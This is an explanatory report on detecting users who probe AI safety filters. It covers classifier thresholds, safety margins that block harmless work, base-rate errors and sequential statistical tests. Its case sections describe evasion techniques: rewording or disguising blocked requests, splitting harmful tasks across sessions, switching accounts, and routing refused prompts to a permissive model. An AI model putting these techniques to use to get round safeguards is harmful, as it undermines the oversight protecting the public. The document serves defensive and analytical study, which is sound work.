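# Account-Level Detection of Adversarial Probing against AI Safety Filters

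## Safety filters, accounts and what a user sees when blocked

Account-level detection of adversarial probing means examining an account's history to find people who are trying to get past an AI system's safeguards. Companies that sell access to large language models use safety filters, which are automated classifiers, separate from the main model, that block or divert requests or answers they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets the model or the filter to let through what it is meant to block. Finding one that works against a good filter usually takes many attempts, and the failed attempts remain in the provider's logs.

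Expert testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They made about 198,000 attempts, according to a United Nations University summary. No attack produced answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. Still, when Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it wrote that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. Its goal, which depends on monitoring attempts, was to make them "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone used them at scale.

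### One request through the layers

Take a web developer who pastes in the login code of her own online shop and asks the model to look for security holes.

The account a user sends a request from partly determines the outcome, because it affects which filters apply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser filters, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use it.

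The system then checks what she asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version of the model, describes two stages. The first uses a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and takes as input the numbers the main model computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model reads those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block.

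The split exists largely to save computing power. Anthropic modelled this system on an earlier one, in which the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, according to the United Nations University summary. The final decision gave the probe's score a weight of 55% and the second classifier's 45%. The earlier system refused 0.05% of production traffic. If both percentages describe the same traffic, about one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a refusal, so an alarm from the first stage is weak evidence on its own.

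If no filter flags the request, the main model either answers or refuses, since it has been trained to refuse some requests independently of the filters. A filter also checks the answer, because an innocent-looking question can produce a harmful reply. Older filters examined answers in isolation, which left weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* read each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

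The last layer, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring, reviews stored traffic for patterns of misuse. This review has time to compare a request with those from previous weeks, whereas live filters must decide within moments, usually based on one conversation.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

This kind of filter gives each request a score that rises with the estimated chance that the request is harmful. The provider sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any request that scores above it. Each recorded block is a flag. A false positive is a flag on a harmless request, and a false negative is a harmful request that the filter lets through.

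Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 requests come in on one day and 20 of them are harmful. The same filter might perform like this at two settings:

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked (of 20) | 14 | 19 |
| Harmful requests missed | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked (of 9,980) | 10 | 200 |
| Share of all blocks that hit a harmful request | 58% | 9% |

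Lowering the threshold stops five more harmful requests and blocks 190 more harmless ones. A provider may well accept that trade if the five could have led to a working cyberattack or a pathogen. But it should keep in mind that at the lower setting, as the bottom row shows, ten out of eleven flags fall on people who did nothing wrong. A more accurate filter could reduce both errors at once, but it requires better training data and more time than changing a threshold, which anyone can do in an afternoon.

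### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users, because the alternative was to hold back the model's other abilities as well.

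In a later post on its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories. It labeled two of them "dual use", meaning that the same skill is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
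| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

The second row is the hard case. Penetration testers break into systems as criminals do, and a well-written request from either may read the same. Anthropic describes the difference as "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Neither fact is in the text of the request, so analyzing the text better cannot fully solve the problem.

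When a request to Fable 5 was blocked, the system usually told the user and passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which answered instead. The web developer's request belongs in the third row unless the flaws in her code are unusually deep, and it had a fair chance of being passed to Opus 4.8.

At launch, Anthropic said the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Its older filters covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported a 0.38% rise in refusals, and the successor system lowered the refusal rate to 0.05% of traffic. These older figures count single exchanges rather than sessions, so they are not directly comparable with the newer one, but the increase is still large. If 5% of sessions triggered a filter at random, a person with twenty sessions a month would have a 64% chance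 of triggering one at least once that month.

Some users see more flags on harmless requests than others. A novelist may never see one, while a hospital's security team may see several in a morning. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, after a suspension of about two and a half weeks, it said that the filter it had added flagged even more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A handful of flags on a Fable 5 account from the summer of 2026 is therefore what ordinary technical work would produce.

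Anthropic has since narrowed the filters in three steps. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained filter had cut biology diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and study questions. Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In November, Fable 5.2 cut blocks by about another 55% in early testing, with cuts of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Together, the two cybersecurity cuts would leave about a sixth of the summer's blocks, but this is only a rough estimate because Anthropic measured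 them on different mixes of products.

Part of the September drop came from a policy change rather than a more accurate filter. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, so the web developer now gets her answer from Fable itself. It still may not search compiled programs, where Anthropic considers the technique more commonly offensive. The change does not seem to have made the filters miss more harmful requests. Fable 5.1's filters reached the top score on Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity exchanges and held up about as well as Fable 5's against an automated attacker. The safety margin is still wide, however. Fable 5.1 blocked more defensive coding work than Anthropic's Opus 5 did, and Fable 5.2 still diverts penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

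These changes make any long record harder to interpret. A provider may flag a request in July and allow the same kind of request in September, so a reviewer who only counts flags will hold the July request against the user even though the newer policy allows it.

### What a block tells the user

A block tells the user that the filter stopped this wording. The score stays hidden, so the user cannot tell whether the request was just over the threshold or far above it. The notice therefore carries one bit of information, though it can carry slightly more. When a filter fires, Fable 5.2 sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, so a user who can tell which model replied also learns which filter fired.

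The web developer can use this bit to understand why her answer came from a weaker model, and then rephrase, go elsewhere or apply for looser filters. A person testing the filter can use it to measure what the filter blocks. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, but twenty perfectly chosen questions could in principle pick out one possibility from a million. Real questions about a language filter are less efficient, because wordings do not line up in a neat order from safe to harmful. An attacker still learns by combining the answers to a series of requests, and a filter that judges each request separately cannot detect the series.

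In the robustness test described in the Anthropic system card, the simulated attacker learns of every block and has 400 calls to the model in which to use that information.

Fable 5 at first gave degraded answers to requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic switched to notifying people after protests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* directed its main criticism at this safeguard, and found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but defensible because they tell users when they trigger. The protests are understandable, since a customer who knows that silent degradation happens has reason to doubt every mediocre answer, including those that no filter touched. Silence would also hide less than it seems to, because a determined tester can compare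 the quality of answers. Providers will therefore probably keep telling users when a request is blocked, and a provider that wants to limit what people learn from this has to look at how often, and in what pattern, they test the filters.

### Request, conversation, account, organisation

A provider can pass judgement at four levels, and they differ in what evidence is available and in who suffers from a mistake.

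Judging each request on its own is the fastest method, and it gives the same sentence the same score whoever sends it. If a request is wrongly blocked, the user loses one answer. Judging the whole conversation lets the filter use the previous twenty messages, for example, to interpret a vague request such as "and the next step?" The second-stage classifier in Fable 5.1 works at this level. This method can't link a user's activity across separate chats.

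The account links those conversations, so the provider can see whether forty flags came from forty different tasks or from one task reworded forty times. A filter limited to a single conversation can't detect this. The provider has to keep the traffic for a while to make the comparison, and Anthropic gave attacks that run across many requests as one reason for storing Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. A mistaken sanction on an account can deprive the user of far more than one answer, because it may carry over from one conversation to the next.

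An account does not always represent one person. A software company may send requests from thousands of its own customers through one account, and a single reckless customer can then give the whole account a bad record. This is one reason to judge organisations separately. Another is that an organisation can prove who is asking and with what authority, which the text of a request cannot do. Anthropic's two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and for the life sciences, give vetted applicants access to models with looser filters in their own field while the other safeguards stay in place. A penetration tester who joins should collect fewer flags for the same work.

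Large customers can also review their own traffic. Under a scheme Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, business customers keep the stored traffic on cloud systems they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. These staff know who was on shift and what the job was, which Anthropic does not, but they also have their own reasons to find nothing wrong.

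## What probing is and how it differs from borderline use

Probing means sending requests to learn where a filter's boundary lies or how to cross it. Requests count as probing because of their purpose, not their topic or number. For example, a student studying for an exam might ask how a poison acts on the nerves because she wants the explanation, while a tester might send the same question to see whether the filter reacts, and may not read the answer at all.

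One way to tell them apart, in principle, is to imagine that the provider publishes a complete list of what its filter blocks. The tester would have nothing left to find out, but the student would still send her question because she couldn't learn any pharmacology from the list. Her request is borderline use because it has an ordinary purpose and its content happens to lie near the boundary.

Rewording makes probing harder to distinguish from borderline use, because a user with a harmless request also wants to learn which wording gets through. If she adds a true fact that the filter lacked, such as that she owns the server she is testing, she gives it a better basis for its decision. If she hides or invents facts to disguise the request, she is looking for a way past the filter, even when the task is harmless. A rough test is whether her approach depends on the provider not knowing what she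 is really doing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one of the clearest published cases of probing. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique against the safeguards that keep the reasoning hidden. Most of the techniques failed, and the lab then built a larger operation on those that worked. Someone who only wanted an answer would not need so many variations, and the later operation shows that the lab was looking for techniques it could reuse.

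### Content, crossing and harm

People who suspect an account often fail to distinguish between content near the filter's boundary, intent to get past the filter, and intent to do harm. Any of these can occur without the others.

| Example | Content near or over the boundary | Intent to cross the filter | Intent to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how snake venom lowers blood pressure | Yes | No | No |
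| A curious user sends a bread recipe to check that the filter ignores it, before trying something stronger | No | Yes | No |
| A company runs romance chatbots that pose as real people | No | No | Yes |
| A penetration tester disguises authorised work to get it past the filter | Yes | Yes | No |
| An amateur asks outright for ransomware | Yes | No | Yes |
| A criminal tries one disguise after another for the same malware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

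The venom question is ordinary coursework. Anthropic pointed out that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The chatbot example also comes from a real case. Anthropic found a studio whose dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, while advertising the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of any companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception, so a filter had nothing to flag.

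Amateurs who openly state malicious aims are less dangerous than they sound. Anthropic's report treats this openness as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated, since capable actors hide their aims.

Providers' rules partly follow these distinctions. OpenAI tells users that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent account closure, but that circumventing security controls may. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the prohibited uses, alongside terrorism and weapons development. The curious user with the bread recipe may therefore break a rule without wishing anyone ill, so a reviewer cannot infer harm from the violation alone.

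### Misuse that never trips a filter

Someone who already knows what the filter allows can do harm using only allowed requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studied attackers who split a harmful task into requests that look harmless. Filters that judge one exchange at a time struggle to detect these attacks. *Magnet* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a login form in one session and for code that sends email in another. Web developers often need both, but together they make up most of a phishing kit.

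Covert misuse differs from probing in that it may produce no flags. Probing tends to produce them because a person looking for a boundary will keep running into it. One man in the Anthropic report, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to source goods for what Anthropic judged to be Russian government and defence customers. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. A search for accounts with many flags would miss him, so a clean record is poor evidence of innocence. The *Magnet* detector instead adds up what a user has obtained across sessions and gives less weight to what the user claims to want.

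Probing and borderline use can occur in the same operation. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through, partly because its members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. The blocked requests would have left flags for a reviewer to find, but the disguised requests looked like ordinary engineering.

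### What people do after a block

A single blocked request says little about purpose. The messages that follow are more useful, because the user can now react to the block.

| What the user does next | How borderline use would explain it | How probing would explain it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons the request | The weaker model's answer was good enough, or the question did not matter much | One block was all the user needed to learn | Borderline use, weakly |
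| Clarifies | The new details are true and make the task more specific | The user invents a purpose, often a new one each time | Borderline use, unless the stories conflict |
| Rewords while the goal stays fixed | The first wording was clumsy | The user removes signs of harm and keeps the harmful part | Neither, until someone compares the versions |
| Varies one element and keeps the rest | A developer is hunting for the sentence that breaks an app | The user is measuring the filter | Probing, though not necessarily hostile probing |
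| Switches account | The user has one account for work and one for home | A new account takes up the blocked series where it stopped | Probing, if it happens repeatedly |

A user's behavior after a prompt gets past the filter may distinguish probing from borderline use better than any row of the table. Someone who wants an answer usually stops after getting it, while someone studying the filter has reason to continue, to find out why that version passed and whether the same change works elsewhere.

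Reviewers also tend to see what they expect to see. *TRACE* (2026) uses a language model to judge a conversation and makes it write out the strongest innocent and adversarial readings before scoring. It must assess whether a reasonable person with the stated purpose would ask these questions in this order, and whether the follow-ups narrow towards dangerous practical details. Both questions are useful for human reviewers too, but they rely only on the text of the conversation, so an attacker who has prepared a consistent story can pass them.

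### Seven hard cases

**A penetration tester with a contract** routinely works near the boundary. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code had started blocking exploit development that it had allowed days earlier. The researcher Tim Becker resumed several sessions and got the same error every time. In a provider's log, this would appear as a burst of flags across several conversations. Resuming unfinished work teaches a person very little about where the boundary lies, so the pattern fits borderline use much better than probing. Stating the scope of the engagement also fits borderline use, but a criminal can write the same statement, which is one reason providers offer vetted access. A bank can authorise a tester to break into its network but not to break the AI provider's filter, so a tester who begins to disguise the work is probing even if they have a contract.

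A novelist who rewords a refused scene can look like an attacker, because attackers also use fiction. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation for a tool that developers can add to their own apps, describes a detector focused on "adversarial intent" and "not on general harmful content itself". That is the right target, but the tool's warning signs include role-playing and fictional framing used to justify restricted content. Checking which part of the request stays the same across attempts helps distinguish novelists from attackers. If the scene involves chemistry, for example, a novelist will usually keep the characters and the tension and let the chemistry become vague, because readers do not need it. If the characters and plot change between attempts but the demand for exact chemistry stays, probing becomes the better explanation.

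OpenAI's published accuracy figures are weak evidence that a detector would recognize a novelist's questions about poisoning as innocent. The best model in OpenAI's test separated attacks from innocent conversations almost perfectly, but the innocent conversations were synthetic and based on prompts already labelled harmless and non-adversarial, so few would resemble the novelist's.

**A toxicology student** can collect more flags than either of them. Fable models still divert many toxicology topics by design, and her reading list is mostly those topics. After a block, she gets an answer from the weaker model, which may well be enough, and moves on to the next topic, where the same thing happens. The provider sees many flags on many different questions, most of them asked once. That is a strong sign of borderline use, because someone trying to get past the filter would retry the blocked questions.

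A coding agent may retry a blocked request before any human knows about the block. According to Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code, the program re-sends a request once if the output filter stops the response early enough, and shows an error only if the filter stops the second response as well. Some agents also rephrase. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested AI agents with a search tool that refused to return results. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from an average of 2.2 searches to 4.3 when the tool refused, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3. These numbers may not carry over to safety filters, but they show that a series of reworded attempts can result from the choice of model. An identical copy seconds after a block points to software. Judging a longer automated series requires checking what the operator asked the agent to do, since attackers use agents too.

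The agent's owner may not have written the text that triggered the block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and web search results.

**A curious user testing limits** is probing by definition, and often readily admits it. The record would typically show one evening of attempts on unrelated topics, with no project behind them and no use of anything that got through. This behaviour provides evidence of an intent to get past the filter, but hardly any evidence of an intent to harm.

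**An unpaid security researcher** is a harder case because she uses the same method as a serious attacker. She varies one element at a time, keeps notes, and continues after a success to see how general it is. She may open a second account to check that the result holds there. Any row of the table that points to probing will be correct, because she is probing. Unlike the attacker, she reports the weakness instead of using it, but the provider may have restricted her long before then. Some researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a promise made in advance not to punish good-faith testing.

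When thousands of an app's customers share one account, reviewers can't assume that its requests have a single purpose. If one customer abandons a blocked request and another rewords a different one, the combined log can look like one person trying different requests. Reviewers should first check whether the reworded requests share a goal. It is better still if the app identifies its users. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend access for the whole organisation.

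### "This user keeps rewording blocked requests"

Several of these people reword, and a hurried reviewer could apply the same argument to all of them:

1. The filter blocked a request from this user, who then sent several reworded versions.
2. The user knew about the block and chose to reword.
3. Someone who rewords a blocked request wants the new version to get through.
4. Someone who wants a blocked request to get through wants the filter to miss something it ought to block.
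5. Therefore, this user means to evade the filter.

Premise 1 may be false for the shared account, and premise 2 may be false for the coding agent, so both are worth checking. If one person sent every message and read every notice, premise 3 is almost trivially true, but the argument still fails at premise 4. Filters block some harmless requests by mistake and, where there is a safety margin, others on purpose. A person whose harmless request is blocked can want it to get through without wanting the filter to miss anything harmful.

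Providers tell people to reword blocked requests. Anthropic's help page tells Fable users that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells people whose request is allowed to try again with a narrower scope. Microsoft's standard error message asks the user to modify the prompt and retry. Bennis (2024), in *The response was filtered*, reported getting that message while extracting facts from product focus groups where nobody had said anything violent. A provider that treats rewording as proof of probing would be punishing customers for following its instructions.

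People also reword requests when a chatbot's answer disappoints them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of user messages retried an earlier request with some feedback or clarification, and another 4.8% simply repeated it. After the fifth turn, the share with feedback rose to 83%. A language model classified the messages, and users were reacting to unsatisfactory answers of every kind, so the figures don't measure how often people reword after a block. They do suggest that long conversations with many second attempts are normal.

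A reasonable objection is that some blocks stop what the provider means to withhold, rather than catching a request by mistake or as a safety margin. Anthropic, for example, wants to keep Fable out of professional toxicology for now, so a toxicologist who gets a research question through has obtained something Anthropic intended to withhold, however good the research. Premise 4 is true for such requests. But a reviewer would still need to know that the request was in that category, which the rewording can't establish, and the argument's conclusion still doesn't show harm.

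Premise 4 becomes defensible if it is narrowed to people who reword a request to disguise it. Reviewers must then compare the versions, which can be difficult. OpenAI's page advises cybersecurity users to focus on a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details they do not need. An honest user who takes this advice will send a second version with a more respectable purpose and fewer alarming details, as will a dishonest one. The page correctly adds that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed, but a reviewer can apply that principle only by knowing what the user was doing.

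### The biology cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. At least three had led to bans in May. The cases are a good test of the distinctions above because Anthropic could see far more than a series of flags.

| Research | What the filters did | What the users concealed |
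|---|---|---|
| Grant application on making chikungunya virus more transmissible, linked to a military institute | Blocked all the exchanges about it | A platform serving dozens of researchers hid its region and sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Did not stop the work on Anthropic's weakest models | The researcher's region and identity |
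| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family of smallpox and mpox | Let it through, as the stated aim was a weakened virus | A reseller served more than a dozen customers through one account |
| Venom molecules for painkillers and antidepressants | Largely let it through, by design | The researcher's region |
| Computer redesign of toxins, mostly described as therapeutic | Largely let it through, by design | The researcher's region, and the toxins' identity in progress reports |

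Anthropic's firmest evidence was of people evading its regional restrictions, which block access to Claude in certain countries and are separate from the safety filter. Anyone in those countries has to get around the restrictions to use Claude at all, whether to work on a vaccine, a weapon or homework, so evading them is little evidence of what the person intends to do.

Only the chikungunya case offers strong evidence of intent to avoid the filter, and that evidence concerns the platform's developer more than the virologists. The developer built a test that passed only if a prompt Claude would normally refuse went to the more permissive model instead. This was deliberate avoidance but not quite probing, because the developer aimed to go around the filter rather than learn how to get something through it. The developer told Claude the code was a remedy for excessive refusals, which may have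 been accurate for customers with harmless projects.

It is also unclear from whom the toxin researcher meant to hide details. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in quarterly progress reports imprecise, so the vagueness may have been meant for the readers of those reports and not for Anthropic.

Other claims in the report are inferences. Anthropic concluded from later research documents that the chikungunya work had gone beyond a funding proposal, which seems likely. It also concluded that its filters had led the bird-flu researcher to use weaker models. That is plausible, but the case study describes no blocked attempt on a stronger model, and people choose older models for other reasons, such as price.

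Anthropic said of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Outside experts were more cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who noted that the pathogens are current public health threats and that studying them is not suspicious on its own. Military institutes, including American ones, also do research to protect their troops. Koblentz said that getting around access controls could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can indicate a weapons programme, or just a wish for the best tools. To judge which, he would want the researchers' publication record, their institution's affiliations and funding, and evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

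Outsiders cannot collect any of that, because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries. It had a decent reason, since naming people it does not accuse could endanger them, but without the names any link to a weapons programme remains unknown. Gounder adds that Anthropic did not say whether the competitor's model answered the requests that Claude refused. A separate 30-day sweep of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which is a reason not to infer too much from an affiliation.

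In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic cited violations of its regional restrictions as grounds for the bans. It could establish those violations without deciding what anyone meant to do with the research.

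## What a record of flags can show about intent

For most suspicious accounts, a provider's only evidence is a history of requests, some of which its filter flagged, rather than a violation as clear as evading a regional restriction. The chance that the account's owner is probing depends on how common probing is, how often the filter flags probers, and how often it flags other users. The last of these is the main difficulty, because other users include penetration testers and toxicology students, whose legitimate requests may also be flagged.

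### Rare behaviour and false alarms

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are probing. Outsiders can only guess at it, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is probing. Its detector catches 99% of the probers and wrongly identifies 0.1% of the other accounts as probing.

| | Probing | Not probing |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
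| Alarm | 9,900 | 99,990 |
| No alarm | 100 | 99,890,010 |

Only 9% of the alarms are correct. The detector wrongly flags only one ordinary account in a thousand, but there are so many ordinary accounts that these false alarms outnumber the probers it catches by ten to one. Taking the 99% as the chance that a given alarm is correct is the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) shows how this limits the automated search for break-ins in a computer network's logs. In its example, a small network writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching about ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to a break-in. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, the rate in the account example, about 2% of its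 alarms would be genuine.

When Axelsson lowered the detection rate for break-ins from 100% to 70%, the share of alarms that were genuine fell only from 66% to 58%. Similarly, for the accounts, catching every prober would raise the share of correct alarms only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise it to about 50%. A provider that wants alarms it can trust should therefore first reduce false alarms on innocent accounts.

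Even if half the alarms are correct, the people who read them may stop trusting the system. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

### Wald's sequential test

Because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes that computer networks wait for further signals before responding. This approach also suits accounts, since they keep producing evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long to wait in the 1940s.

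Wald's method uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the account is probing than if it is not. Bayes' theorem says how to combine these ratios with the base rate:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio of first observation × ratio of second observation × …

The simple multiplication is correct only if the observations are independent, meaning that, for a given kind of user, one flag does not make the next more likely.

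In Wald's test, the observer updates the product of the ratios after each observation and compares it with two thresholds. The observer concludes that the account is probing if the product rises above the upper threshold, concludes that it is ordinary if the product falls below the lower one, and otherwise waits for more observations. The upper threshold is the desired detection rate divided by the acceptable false-alarm rate, so rates of 99% and 1% give a threshold of 99. The lower threshold is the share of probers the observer is willing to miss divided by the share of ordinary users it wants to clear, which here is 1% divided by 99%, or about 0.01.

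Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used this test to catch network scanners, outsiders who try a network's addresses one after another to find vulnerable servers. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail, much as probers run into a filter because they don't know where its boundary lies. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of ordinary visitors' connections succeed but only 20% of scanners' do, so each failure multiplies the product by four and each success divides it by four. Three failures in a row bring it to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, which is over the threshold. They called the method Threshold Random Walk because the product moves up and down until it reaches one of the two thresholds.

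Researchers replayed a day of traffic from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to test their scanner-detection method. It caught every scanner that the laboratory's own system had flagged, after about four attempts on average. The laboratory's system, which counted addresses up to 20, had needed about 21. Over a larger set that included suspected scanners, the new method caught 96% and the laboratory's system 15%. That comparison is less convincing, because the researchers had identified the suspects mainly by their high share of failed connections, which their method also measures, and they called the argument "nearly circular".

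A provider can't copy the threshold of 99, because Wald's thresholds don't account for the base rate. At Berkeley, about 39% of the outside machines that contacted the laboratory that day fell into categories it already knew to be bad. At that base rate, a ratio of 99 means a 98% chance of guilt, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it means only a 1% chance. To hold false alarms to 1 in 100,000 ordinary accounts while catching 99% of probers, the provider would need a threshold of about 99,000.

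### A worked example: five flags in ten requests

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose the filter flags 2% of the requests that ordinary users send and 30% of those that probers send. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 15 (30 divided by 2), and a request that passes without a flag has a ratio of about 0.71 (70 divided by 98). Five flags and five clean requests together give

15⁵ × 0.714⁵ ≈ 141,000.

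The odds before the evidence were 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by 141,000 gives about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance that the account is probing. Other counts give very different answers:

| Flags in ten requests | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the account is probing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 1 in 290,000 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 320 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 6,700 | 40% |
| 5 | 141,000 | 93% |
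| 6 | 3.0 million | 99.7% |

One flag in ten requests slightly lowers the suspicion, because the nine clean requests outweigh it. Each additional flag among the ten multiplies the odds by 21, so an account goes from almost certainly innocent at three flags to probably guilty at five.

The result is very sensitive to the 2% because the curve is so steep. If the five flags date from a period when the filter flagged 6% of ordinary requests and still flagged 30% of probers' requests, each flag has a ratio of 5, and the result falls from 93% to about 7%. A provider that changes its filter as often as Anthropic did in 2026 would need a separate set of rates for each version.

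With these figures and a threshold of 99,000, the test would identify a prober after roughly twenty requests on average and clear a typical ordinary user after about seventeen. Clearing makes sense for a day of network traffic, but people keep accounts for years and change how they use them, so a provider would have to restart the test from time to time.

### Professionals whom the filter flags as often as probers

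The example's decisive weakness is that it includes only two kinds of user. A penetration tester works near the filter's boundary all day, and the filter may well flag 30% of her requests, the same share as a prober's. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 30/30, or 1, and the ratio of a clean request is also 1. Multiplying these ratios over any number of requests still gives 1, so flag counts cannot separate her from a prober.

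Adding her colleagues to the example shows how much damage this does. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to someone with legitimate work near the boundary. Among 100 million accounts, that makes 100,000 such people and 10,000 probers. The following table gives the expected number with exactly five flags in their first ten requests:

| Kind of user | Accounts | With five flags in ten requests |
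|---|---|---|
| Probers | 10,000 | 1,029 |
| Professionals and students near the boundary | 100,000 | 10,292 |
| Other users | about 99.9 million | 73 |

The chance that an account is probing has fallen from 93% to 9%. The count has removed all but 73 of the ordinary users, but it doesn't change the ratio of ten professionals to one prober, and collecting more requests wouldn't either. After a thousand requests, the provider would be almost certain that an account belonged to either a professional or a prober, but the chance that it was probing would still be 1 in 11.

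Jung and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Their method wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 harmless machines it judged at Berkeley, and 29 of those were web crawlers and proxies. A crawler does scan the network, but it does so to index addresses for a search engine. A proxy passes on traffic from many people, as a company's shared account with an AI provider does. Both would probably keep making failed connections no matter how long anyone watched them.

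Three of the other false alarms were easier to fix. The machines involved had been replying to connections that the laboratory had opened, but the laboratory's computers had rejected the replies. Jung and colleagues suggested keeping a list of "friendly hosts" that the laboratory had contacted first. The list would clear such machines without changing the thresholds, because it records who made contact first, which the count of failures doesn't show.

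### Evidence that can separate them

To tell professionals from probers, a provider needs to find behavior that is more common in one group, and what a user does after a block is a good candidate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that probers respond to a block with a close variant of the same request 60% of the time and professionals 20% of the time. Each such response then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the responses were independent, five of them would raise the odds that the user is a prober from 1:10 to about 24:1, whereas five more flags would leave the odds at 1:10.

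Software can measure how similar an account's successive attempts are, and this similarity contributes to the evidence of intent. Strong disagreement between two filters that normally agree can also contribute. Even a small difference between adversarial users and legitimate professionals can be useful, but a provider has to know its size, which means studying how legitimate professionals respond to blocks. A comparison with the average user would be misleading because the average user hardly ever sees a block.

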